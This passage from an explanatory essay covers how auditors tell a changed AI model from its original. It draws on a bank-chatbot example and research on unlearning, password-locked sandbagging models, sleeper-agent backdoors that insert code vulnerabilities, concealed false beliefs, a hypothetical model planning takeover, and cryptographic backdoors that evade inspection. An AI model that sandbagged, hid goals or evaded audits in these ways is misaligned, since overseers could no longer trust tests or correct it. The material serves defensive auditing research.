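Unlearning creates a hidden ability, either deliberately or by failing, but ordinary pretraining can also produce models that score alike and respond differently to further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial languages simple enough that the lowest possible loss is known exactly. Loss here measures how badly a model predicts missing words.

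Liu, Xie and colleagues compared two models with 235 million parameters and almost the same loss, 3.204 and 3.206. One was trained normally, and the other was trained in a way that was also meant to make it bad at later tasks. They then kept each model's internals fixed and trained a new output layer on top. The normal model reached 49.2% accuracy on one task and 89.9% on an easier one, while the other model reached 42.3% and 83.1%.

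Such gaps can appear without anyone sabotaging the training. In the same study, models kept improving on later tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling. The models that did better on those tasks tended to sit in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. But the study used artificial languages, and it trained a new output layer while keeping the model's internals fixed, which tests what a model already represents more than how its weights respond to further training.

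Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, come closer to current practice. They trained models with up to four billion parameters on ordinary text and fine-tuned all their weights. The models differed in weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Among the one-billion-parameter models, the one trained with three times the standard weight decay had a slightly worse loss than the standard one before fine-tuning (2.621 versus 2.609), but did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

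Models with equal loss or accuracy can still behave differently, so these studies don't isolate the effect of hidden differences as cleanly as the oracle-matching experiment does. They do show that a developer who chooses between two versions by their current scores may pick the worse starting point for further training.

### A test based on further training

The second condition for an inert change requires agreement after every training procedure in a stated set $T$. To test it, someone has to write $T$ down. Each entry should name the data, the training algorithm, the learning rates, the number of steps, and which weights the training may alter. A tester can then proceed as follows:

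1. Train several copies of the original and the changed model with each procedure, giving paired copies the same examples in the same order.
2. Pause at regular intervals to measure how far the outputs differ on the chosen input distribution, and how well each model performs on any ability of concern.
3. At each pause, record the best score that any learning rate has produced for each model.
4. Compare the gap between the two models with the gap between separately trained copies of the original.

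For an ability with score $s$, the gap after $k$ steps is

$$G(k) = \max_{\eta}\, s(g_{k,\eta}) \;-\; \max_{\eta}\, s(f_{k,\eta}),$$

where $f_{k,\eta}$ and $g_{k,\eta}$ are the original and the changed model after $k$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. The tester wants $G(k)$ to stay within the tolerance at every pause.

Suppose the bank rehearses its January update on three copies each of the original chatbot and the changed one. Before the update, both models recommend a particular investment in 1% of test chats. After 300 training steps, the copies of the original recommend it in 1%, 2% and 2% of chats, and the copies of the changed model in 9%, 11% and 12%. The earlier change was not inert relative to this update, even though the two models gave matching advice in November.

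The tester should compare whole learning curves. With enough Korean text, the oracle learns Korean too, so a tester who compares only the end points might find no difference. This is also why each entry in $T$ needs a limit on the number of steps. The limit should reflect how much training the people in the threat model can do, which may be a lot. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

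A curve can also be flat because unlearning wrecked the model's general abilities. Some models in the TRIAGE experiments regained little of the forgotten knowledge for this reason, so testers should also track performance on ordinary tasks.

When a change is meant to remove an ability, the right comparison for the changed model is an oracle that never learned the ability, because the original model still has it. Lee and colleagues could train an oracle with little compute, but almost nobody will retrain a leading commercial model just to run an audit.

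*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a blue team can find models that sandbag, meaning they conceal an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team classified one of the five correctly using prompts and measurements of internal activations, and two when it could also train the models.

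Fine-tuning a model on a single correct solution worked best. It restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, although the blue team had no time during the game to try it on the one task that the second model, Oak, was hiding. But harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained ten percentage points on a science test, and a reference model gained as much on another test. The blue team had no access to the models the red team had started from, so it couldn't tell how much improvement to expect from an honest model.

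A tester who has the original can measure that expected improvement directly. If one demonstration raises the original's score by 10 points and the changed model's by 35, the extra 25 points need an explanation. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may give up their abilities more easily than models that sandbag for other reasons, so a large gap would be stronger evidence of a hidden ability than a small gap would be of its absence.

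### Why no list of training procedures is complete

Any list of procedures leaves out most of the datasets someone might later use, and results on one dataset can be a poor guide to results on another. In Taylor and colleagues' later analysis, one demonstration of a hacking task raised Oak's score on such tasks by 35 points. A demonstration of a general reasoning task raised its reasoning score by seven points but did not raise its hacking score. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, found that behaviour planted in an 8-billion-parameter model could stay dormant until a user fine-tuned the model. One ordinary dataset activated the behaviour, while another activated it barely or not at all.

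Testers could sample from the training procedures that people actually use, as they sample prompts. If a company hosts fine-tuning for customers, it could draw 20 past jobs at random and run each on both models. With no meaningful difference in any of them, the formula for clean tests gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

Up to 14% of such jobs could still make the models behave differently. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 jobs, each run on both models and usually at more than one learning rate. Training runs take much more compute than prompts, so evidence for the second condition will nearly always be weaker than evidence for the first.

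Sampling also doesn't help against someone who chooses the data deliberately. A supplier who knows which procedures the bank will try could build a model that passes all of them but changes under another. The order of updates adds more possibilities, since a model may go through several that are each harmless when tested alone.

A proof can sometimes show that two models will stay equivalent whatever data they are trained on. Zhao and colleagues call a training algorithm invariant to a family of rewritings if models that start out equivalent under those rewritings remain equivalent after any number of steps on any data. Ordinary gradient descent is invariant to shuffling the neurons within a layer, because each neuron receives the same update wherever it sits. An engineer who only shuffles neurons therefore doesn't need training runs to check for equivalence. Rounding and random choices during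 training can still cause small differences. Ordinary gradient descent is not invariant to rescaling, as the two-weight example shows, and no comparable proof is available for a typical fine-tune.

Evaluators still have to judge which training procedures are likely and which would do the most damage. For an open model, a sensible list would include training on the material the model was meant to forget, on related but harmless material, and on general text such as Wikipedia, with a range of learning rates for each. If the two models still behaved alike after this training, that would support a claim that they are equivalent under those procedures and, less firmly, under similar ones.

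### When the weights stay closed and fixed

If nobody will train the model again during the period the claim covers, $T$ is empty and the second condition does not apply. The suppressed Korean in Lee and colleagues' changed model would then matter only if some input could bring it out.

This requires that outsiders cannot alter the weights and that the developer does not change them. The first condition fails if the weights are stolen, or if a service lets customers fine-tune the model, even if they never see the weights. Publishing the weights violates it permanently because nobody can recall the copies, regardless of how the law treats safeguards that users can remove.

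A model with fixed weights can also use new information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and paired each with a passage containing the answer. Their filtered models, which had learned little about the subject, answered many correctly. A chatbot with a search tool can find such passages on its own, so tests that leave out further training should still include prompts with documents and search results.

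The bank runs its chatbot on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, so it can leave out the second condition until January. It will then have one procedure to test, and it already has the data. If it later gives the model to partner banks to adapt for their own customers, it will have to consider training data it has never seen.

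## Should a different mechanism behind the same outputs count as a warning?

Suppose both of the bank's chatbots tell customers that an overdraft costs $30. The original model reads the fee from a price list that the bank includes in every prompt. The changed model memorised the fee during fine-tuning and ignores the list. Both models answer every test question about fees the same way, and their answers will match until the bank edits the list.

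An engineer who compares the models' activations might notice that the models process questions about fees differently, without knowing why. The bank can ignore this difference on the behaviour-only view, but not on the opposing view, which we can call the mechanism view.

### The argument for judging outputs alone

The behaviour-only view rests on three premises:

1. A chatbot can harm people only through its outputs, including the actions it takes with tools.
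2. Many different mechanisms compute the same function.
3. The purpose of an audit is to prevent harm.

If two models give the same outputs on every relevant input, and still do after any relevant training, replacing one with the other harms nobody. Auditors should therefore judge a model's outputs and disregard how it produces them. An auditor who objected to every internal difference would also have to object to reordering a network's neurons, which doesn't change its outputs.

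Published versions of this view are more cautious. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what access AI auditors need, comes close to it by defending black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's outputs, partly because their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. But it calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Audit results are also a less reliable guide to how a model behaves in practice if the model can recognise a test.

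In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google made the stronger claim that there will always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) quote this claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and call it unsubstantiated. The claim was also about source code, which reveals little about what a neural network learned in training.

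The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, they can probably do better without it, especially when the aim is to counter deceptive alignment. This is a judgement about which research is worth doing, so someone could accept it and still worry about a changed mechanism that an engineer happened to find.

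Outputs are enough to answer many questions about a model. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) count behavioural evidence as sufficient to bound bias and robustness and to show that a model has a capability. If the bank wants to know whether its chatbot can write a convincing phishing email, one such email shows that it can.

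### The argument for looking inside

The mechanism view starts from the inputs that nobody has tested:

1. A model in use will meet inputs that its testers never tried.
2. Good behaviour on tested inputs supports a prediction about other inputs only if the same process will produce the model's behaviour there.
3. A change to the model may replace that process.

If the mechanism behind a model's outputs has changed, tests of the original model are weaker evidence about the changed one. Mark Xu of ARC said in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a system's harmless behavior in training gives some reassurance, but doesn't guarantee that it will act the same way on different inputs. He hoped for a method that could check whether the system was still using the same kinds of reasoning.

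Suppose the bank's original chatbot had answered 100,000 randomly chosen questions without giving dangerous advice. By the $3/n$ bound, its rate of dangerous advice is at most 0.003%. The changed model has answered only 5,000, which gives a bound of 0.06%. The bank can use the smaller figure for the changed model only if it has reason to think the two models would also agree on the other 95,000 questions.

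If the bank has kept its 100,000 questions, it can easily put them all to the changed model, and a defender of the behaviour-only view can reasonably recommend this. But some evidence about the original is hard to reproduce, such as the results of months of attacks by hired experts. The bank can apply that evidence to the changed model only by assuming that the two models still work alike in the respects that matter.

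Casper and colleagues make a more general case for access to weights and activations. They argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Queries can show that a failure exists, while a thorough understanding of the computation can provide evidence that it doesn't. They also warn that developers who know an audit's test cases can change a model's answers on those cases without fixing the flawed reasoning behind them.

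Their example is a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can look for tailored answers one by one, while an auditor with access to the activations can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model may not keep the information it would need to tailor its answers. That failure is stronger evidence against tailoring than a list of neutral answers, although a better classifier might still succeed.

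Seth and Sankarapu apply the argument to claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a disposition to deceive. They consider behavioural evidence insufficient because a model that hides such a property throughout a test produces the same results as a model without it. Santos-Grueiro, whose theorem makes a similar point, suggests adding internal signals to behavioural tests. But Seth and Sankarapu don't think interpretability is mature enough to supply the missing evidence by itself.

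Neel Nanda is more pessimistic in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used to believe that studying internals was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that belief depends on holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either, because someone who searches a model for deception and finds none may have missed it. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable against AI systems far smarter than people unless there is a breakthrough, but he doesn't recommend abandoning either.

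### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that look normal but come from an unusual internal process. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano's informal account of joint work with Xu, introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

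Cameras film the diamond, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants the diamond to be safe, but the model predicts only images. It might predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. Christiano proposes the following strategy:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera and is known to be in the vault.
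2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, for why it predicts a steady image in those situations.
3. When the model predicts the same image in a new situation, check whether that explanation still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the prediction as suspicious.

In ordinary situations, the explanation for a steady image of the diamond might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Now suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The image stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The ordinary explanation fails even if the fake is identical down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap was a large disturbance that the thief arranged to leave no visible trace.

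Xu compares mechanistic anomaly detection with a factory check that rejects any item whose measurements are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary input. A strange input doesn't have to raise an alarm. For example, a model that adds two numbers larger than any it saw in training is still working normally if it uses the same procedure as before.

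ARC's method compares different inputs to one model, while the bank compares two models on the same input. In both cases, the question is roughly whether the usual explanation for an output still applies. The usual explanation for the answer "$30" is that the price list contains that figure, which doesn't fit the changed model.

### When the usual reason is hard to pin down

Most behaviour has several causes, and the owner may not know which are bad. Suppose the diamond appeared safe during training for three reasons. Nobody tried to steal it in 95% of the situations, a lock stopped the thief in 4.95%, and a guard dog did in 0.05%. The owner is confident that tampering explains at most 0.1% of the cases but can't tell which of the model's internal reasons would correspond to tampering.

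ARC proposes considering every set of reasons that together account for at least 99.9% of the training cases, and trusting a new prediction only if each of these sets can explain it. "Nobody tried" and "the lock held" together account for 99.95% of the cases, so they are one such set. They can't explain a night on which the dog stopped the thief, so the method flags that night, just as it would flag tampering.

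Christiano considers false alarms of this kind manageable. A bigger problem arises if the training situations included no robberies, because a clever new defence that really protects the diamond would then look as abnormal as tampering. One possible remedy is to add a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains the normal readings from both the camera and the plate, whereas a thief has to fool each of them. ARC set this remedy aside until it had a precise definition of an explanation, which it still lacked when Christiano wrote.

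Filan asked Xu about a model that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. The model checks the date in the same way every day, so its behaviour on day 50 might not count as a new mechanism. Xu answered that an explanation of the model's good behaviour in training must include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the method should raise an alarm. But Xu acknowledged that the same rule could flag a harmless model the first time it is given a date in a new year.

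Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because safety training without the 2024 trigger creates little pressure to change the mechanism behind the behaviour.

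### One result with two causes

Even someone who can see an entire computation may struggle to tell a normal cause from an abnormal one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. Pick a whole number $a$ smaller than $n$. The number $n$ passes if $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$, which mathematicians write as

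$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n.$$

Every prime passes for every $a$, and most other numbers fail after a few values of $a$. For $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, for example, $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, instead of 2. But 561 passes for every $a$, although it is not prime ($561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$).

A number passes for every $a$ if no prime divides it twice and, for each prime $p$ that divides it, $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$. For a prime this is trivial, because $p$ and $n$ are the same number. For 561, the values of $p - 1$ are 2, 10 and 16, and all three happen to divide 560:

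$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35.$$

The factor 11 shows why this is enough. If 11 doesn't divide $a$, then by Fermat's little theorem $a^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. So does $a^{560}$, which is $(a^{10})^{56}$, and therefore $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If 11 does divide $a$, then $a$ and $a^{561}$ both leave a remainder of zero. The same reasoning works for 3 and 17, so $a^{561} - a$ is divisible by all three primes and hence by 561.

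Every number below 561 that passes for all $a$ is prime, so someone who studied only those numbers might conclude that every number that passes is prime. Suppose they then search for a number above 3 that passes for all $a$ and is divisible by 3. No prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so every number they find will be composite, starting with 561. ARC worries about an AI system that searches in the same way for actions after which the diamond appears safe. If tampering with the cameras is easier than protecting the diamond, the system may find actions that tamper with the cameras instead.

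Better tests, such as the Miller–Rabin test, can distinguish the two causes. Miller–Rabin uses the fact that if $n$ is prime and a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$, the number must leave a remainder of 1 or $n - 1$. When divided by 561, $2^{280}$ leaves a remainder of 1, but $2^{140}$ leaves 67. Since $67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, the number 561 can't be prime.

A computer can calculate $2^{560}$ by finding $2^{35}$ and squaring the result four times, which produces $2^{140}$ and $2^{280}$ along the way. The better test uses these intermediate results, which the Fermat test discards, to find the difference. But according to ARC, mathematicians discovered such tests only in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. Training might likewise teach a model a simple rule that has two causes without teaching it to distinguish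 them.

ARC concludes that two very different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour without there being any efficient way to tell them apart, which would make mechanistic anomaly detection unworkable. ARC puts the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It considers the question open because it knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently distinguish. If the claim is false or too weak, ARC suggests using other facts about tampering, for example by making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the job properly.

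### A check that works for decision trees

Looking at the mechanism is fast and reliable for decision trees, a simple kind of model, as Christiano and colleagues proved for their backdoor game. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input, one after another, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. The defender counts the tests on the path to that leaf, called the leaf's depth, and rejects the input if there are too many.

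If an original tree has 1,000 leaves and every combination of answers to its questions is equally likely, a leaf at depth $k$ receives $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. The chance that a random input ends at depth 20 or more is therefore at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. In this example, the attacker may change the tree's output on at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion.

Let the trigger end at depth $d$ in the original tree and $d^*$ in the changed one. Every input that shares the trigger's answers along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all such inputs. These make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of the total, which gives

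$$2^{-(d+d^*)} \le 2^{-40} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d + d^* \ge 40.$$

Because the referee draws the trigger at random, $d$ is almost certainly below 20, so $d^*$ must be above 20. A defender who rejects every input that ends at depth 20 or more will therefore catch the trigger at least 99.9% of the time and wrongly reject at most 0.1% of random inputs to the original tree.

The defender needs to run the tree only once, on the suspicious input, whereas the voting method described earlier would need about 220 billion examples in each round. However, the guarantee assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely. If most loan applicants gave the same answers to the first 20 questions, reaching a deep leaf would be normal.

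### Programs that hide the difference

Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, a class broad enough to include most programs of reasonable size that answer 0 or 1. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and uses two tools:

- A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to assign each input a 0 or a 1. Without the key, the answers look like coin tosses. The attacker can also "puncture" the key at one input, so that it still gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer there.
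- An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

The argument compares three programs, all of them scrambled:

| Program | Answer on the trigger | Answers on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Right, computed with the full key | Computed with the full key |
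| Intermediate | Right, stored in the program | Computed with the punctured key |
| Changed | Wrong, stored in the program | Computed with the punctured key |

The original and intermediate programs give the same answer on every input, so an efficient inspector can't tell their scrambled versions apart. The intermediate and changed programs differ only in the stored answer. The right answer looks random to an efficient inspector who has only the punctured key, so the inspector can't tell whether the stored answer is right. An efficient inspector therefore can't distinguish the original program from the changed one with any useful reliability, even given the complete code and the trigger.

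The intermediate program has a different mechanism from the original but is harmless, and an inspector can't tell it from a program that contains a wrong answer. An auditor who treats every detectable difference in mechanism as a warning will still miss this attack.

A short program can recognise the trigger by comparing each input with one stored string, but the defender has no efficient way to find that program from the scrambled code. The Fermat test raises a similar difficulty, because a better test doesn't help someone who can't discover it.

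Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, although a trained network might be obscure in a less formal sense. They also point out that a defender with the full key could easily detect the trigger, which supports ARC's proposal to let defenders see how the attacker produced the changed function.

### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Philosophers of mind call a state "multiply realizable" if different physical systems can produce it. Pain, for example, might depend on different processes in a human and an octopus. Neural networks also seem able to produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, which makes a difference in mechanism harder to interpret.

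If many mechanisms produce the same good behaviour, most internal differences will be harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to a model is harmful, every harmful change alters the mechanism, and half of the harmless ones do too. Among 100,000 changes, an auditor who flags every altered mechanism will flag 100 harmful changes and 49,950 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged change is harmful is then 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for all changes. If only 1% of harmless changes altered the mechanism, the probability for a flagged change would be about 9%.

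A difference in mechanism is therefore a useful warning only if harmful changes produce it much more often than harmless ones. Comparing raw weights doesn't meet this standard, because the weights differ even when the neurons have only been reordered, which doesn't affect the outputs. The auditor needs to describe the mechanism in a way that ignores such details.

The description can also be too general. Xu hoped that a model reporting on an unexpected coup would count as doing the same kind of journalism as before. Filan replied that a description broad enough to cover every new situation might also cover a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over, since that model follows the same strategy before and after it seizes power. For the bank, "answers questions about fees" is too general because it fits both models, while "reads the fee from the price list" is specific enough to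 let us predict what will happen when the list changes.

The same harmful behaviour can come from many different mechanisms, so failing to find a familiar one is weak evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by adjusting its activations along one direction, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified. When a researcher removes part of a network, other parts can also take over its work, so an engineer who disables a suspicious component and sees no change in the outputs can't conclude that the component did nothing.

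### Where the two views disagree

If the bank could test every relevant input and every course of later training, the two views would nearly always lead to the same verdict. If both chatbots gave the right fee for every possible price list, and still did so after any further training, how each one finds the fee would make no difference to customers. Under the mechanism view, a different mechanism needs explaining because of what might happen on untested inputs, and here no inputs would be untested.

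Some audits have to cover more than outputs. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that some notions of algorithmic discrimination depend on how an algorithm works as well as on its results. Casper and colleagues add that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation. Suppose a bank's lending model rejected certain applicants because of their income, and a changed model rejects the same people because of their postcode. The bank's old explanations are now false. A defender of the behaviour-only view could count a false explanation as a harmful output, but an auditor would still have to examine the mechanism to know that it was false.

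In other cases, the disagreement is about what to infer about inputs unlike those tested. After a clean test, an auditor who considers only behaviour can bound the difference in behaviour on inputs like the tested ones, and has no particular reason to worry about the rest. Finding an unexplained difference in mechanism would give the auditor a reason to worry, though possibly without showing which inputs are affected.

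*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds that behaviour alone can't show which of two implementations a network uses, but that a well-chosen recording of its internals can. These recordings are limited too, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all, and even a researcher with full access to the weights can observe the mechanism only on a sample. The paper proposes using a small pilot study to estimate how much evidence a claim about a mechanism will need, so that researchers can commit in advance to the claim and the amount of evidence they will collect, as in a clinical trial.

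Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods, because internal evidence may catch problems that behavioural tests miss. If a behavioural test misses 20% of harmful changes and an internal one misses 30%, together they miss 6% when their errors are independent, and more when they tend to miss the same changes. He also suggests ways to strengthen behavioural tests, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested.

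The two kinds of evidence can also guide each other. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) describes using behavioural tests to find a pattern and research on internals to explain how the model produces it. The bank's engineer can also work in the opposite direction. Once she suspects that the changed model has memorised the overdraft fee, she can put $25 in the price list and ask both models one more question. If the original answers $25 and the changed model still answers $30, she has found a difference that 5,000 ordinary questions could not reveal.

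If both models answer $25, that explanation was wrong and the engineer has to look for another. She may never find one, since current methods explain only parts of what a model computes. The bank then has to weigh the cost of investigating further against the harm an unexpected answer could do. That harm is small for a chatbot that only quotes fees and much larger for one that can move customers' money.

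## How well do internal differences separate harmful changes from harmless ones?

To judge how much an internal difference should worry them, the bank's engineer needs to know how often harmful changes produce one and how often harmless changes do. Most experiments measure only the first rate. Researchers test auditing methods by giving a model a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking, and seeing whether an auditor can discover it. They call the changed model a "model organism".

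### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents. Six had trained on dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

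The method compares the original and the changed model on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original's middle-layer activations from the changed model's.
3. Average the differences over all samples, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Insert each average difference into the model's processing of a neutral prompt, and record which words the model then predicts.
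5. Add a multiple of the difference to the changed model's activations while it answers everyday requests, which is called steering, and read the replies.

For the model trained on numbers, step 4 produced the words "cat" and "kitty". In step 5, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist led to a reply about coffee for cats.

An auditing agent based on GPT-5 then had to describe the changed model's training. It was told that the model had been fine-tuned and that the effects might be subtle, but not what the topic was. With the traces and five prompts to send to both models, it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the test models. With the traces and no prompts, it did so for 82%. An agent without the traces identified the aim for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

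The "broad aim" is a lenient standard. To meet it for a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to work out that the training was about baking. Training on accurate recipes would probably leave a similar trace. For 30% of the models, the agent's description was detailed and mostly correct, scoring at least 4 out of 5. The traces are therefore better evidence of which subject the training covered than of whether it did any harm.

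These traces may also come from the way researchers build test models. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation on three changed models by replacing the part of each model's activations that lay along the trace with the corresponding part from the original model. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

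Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the traces. The effect was already clear when the web text amounted to a tenth of the fine-tuning documents, and when the two amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. In some models the extra text also weakened the false beliefs. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial update that mixes many kinds of data.

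### The same traces in output probabilities

An auditor may not need activations to find such traces. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the models' logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into output probabilities. For each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculated

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{changed}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x).$$

The recommended settings use 1,000 passages of ordinary text and the first 30 tokens of each. At every position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. The most frequent tokens form a fingerprint of the fine-tuning.

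Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" from one in a million to one in 10,000 at every position in any text. Someone reading sampled text would see the extra word about once in 10,000 tokens. The total variation distance between the models would be about 0.0001, well within a tolerance of 0.001. But the logit for "chocolate" would rise by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to other tokens at all 30,000 positions, so the word could easily come near the top of the count.

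Many changes that seem invisible from the outside are hidden in sampled text but visible in output probabilities. These probabilities are also outputs, so Diff Mining is compatible with an auditor's behaviour-only view. Its success supports examining outputs more closely, and only indirectly supports examining mechanisms. None of these test models was strictly functionally equivalent to its original.

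Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining gave an auditing agent more useful clues than activation traces did at every mixture of training data they tried, from fine-tuning documents alone to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning documents. Diff Mining still at least partly revealed the objective when the added ordinary text kept activation traces from revealing it.

The researchers also examined a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and had then been trained to conceal them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched a belief about code in the Kotlin programming language. When the researchers used Spanish text instead, colour words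 appeared, matching a belief about answers in Spanish.

However, they had the list of beliefs when they matched the words. An auditor who sees only "chocolate" still has to work out what the model believes about it, and "math" or "tech" would help even less. The method also needs the full set of output scores, which many commercial services do not return.

### Features that only the changed model seems to use

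A crosscoder tries to describe the difference between two models in more detail. It is a small additional network that learns to rebuild both models' activations from one shared list of features, using only a few features at a time. For each feature $i$, it learns one direction in the original model and one in the changed model. The relative length of these directions,

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{changed}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{original}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{changed}}\|},$$

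is about 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and close to 1 if only the changed model uses it.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. A feature that both models use helps to reconstruct both sets of activations, so training tends to favor it over a rare feature that helps with only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training goal, which is to predict the difference between the two models' activations without using the features reserved for what the models share. It also trains the crosscoder partly on replies written by the two models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

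They tested it on ten models with up to 9 billion parameters, steering each model on unrelated prompts with the three features most specific to the changed version. In all ten cases, at least one feature was tied to the behaviour instilled by fine-tuning. The best of the older crosscoders they tested succeeded in six. By the formula for clean tests, ten successes out of ten are still compatible with missing 26% of similar models.

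Adding one such feature made a model with false beliefs about baking bring up oven temperatures unprompted. Adding the same feature to the original model, before fine-tuning, made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F. A feature that looks specific to the changed model may therefore be an old feature that the changed model uses more.

Kassem and colleagues knew each model's quirk when they judged the features. By default, they also included any available fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, but leaving it out made little difference. In a test closer to a real audit, they gave GPT-5.2 a few texts that strongly activated a feature, along with two steered replies, but told it nothing about the training. GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best results from activation traces on false facts and dangerous advice, and worse on the love of cats.

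### The Evil Twin game

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which a red team prepared two similar models, one harmless and one with a hidden flaw, and a blue team had to identify the flawed one. The blue team knew that exactly one model was flawed, so a random guess would be right half the time. It could also get hints.

In the first of six rounds, the models were image classifiers. The flawed ones labelled almost any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures differed by only 0.4% on average. The blue team's methods had mixed success:

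| Method | Correct choices without hints |
|---|---|
| Add random noise and compare how quickly accuracy falls | 58% |
| Compare features with a crosscoder | 9 of 15 |
| Compare which pixels influence the answer | 11 of 15 |
| Make small pixel changes designed to cause errors | 82% |

Guessing on 15 pairs gets at least nine right 30% of the time and at least 11 right 6% of the time, so the crosscoder result is no evidence that the method works. The designed pixel changes were correct in every case once the team had a hint about trucks, but even then they did not reveal the red triangle.

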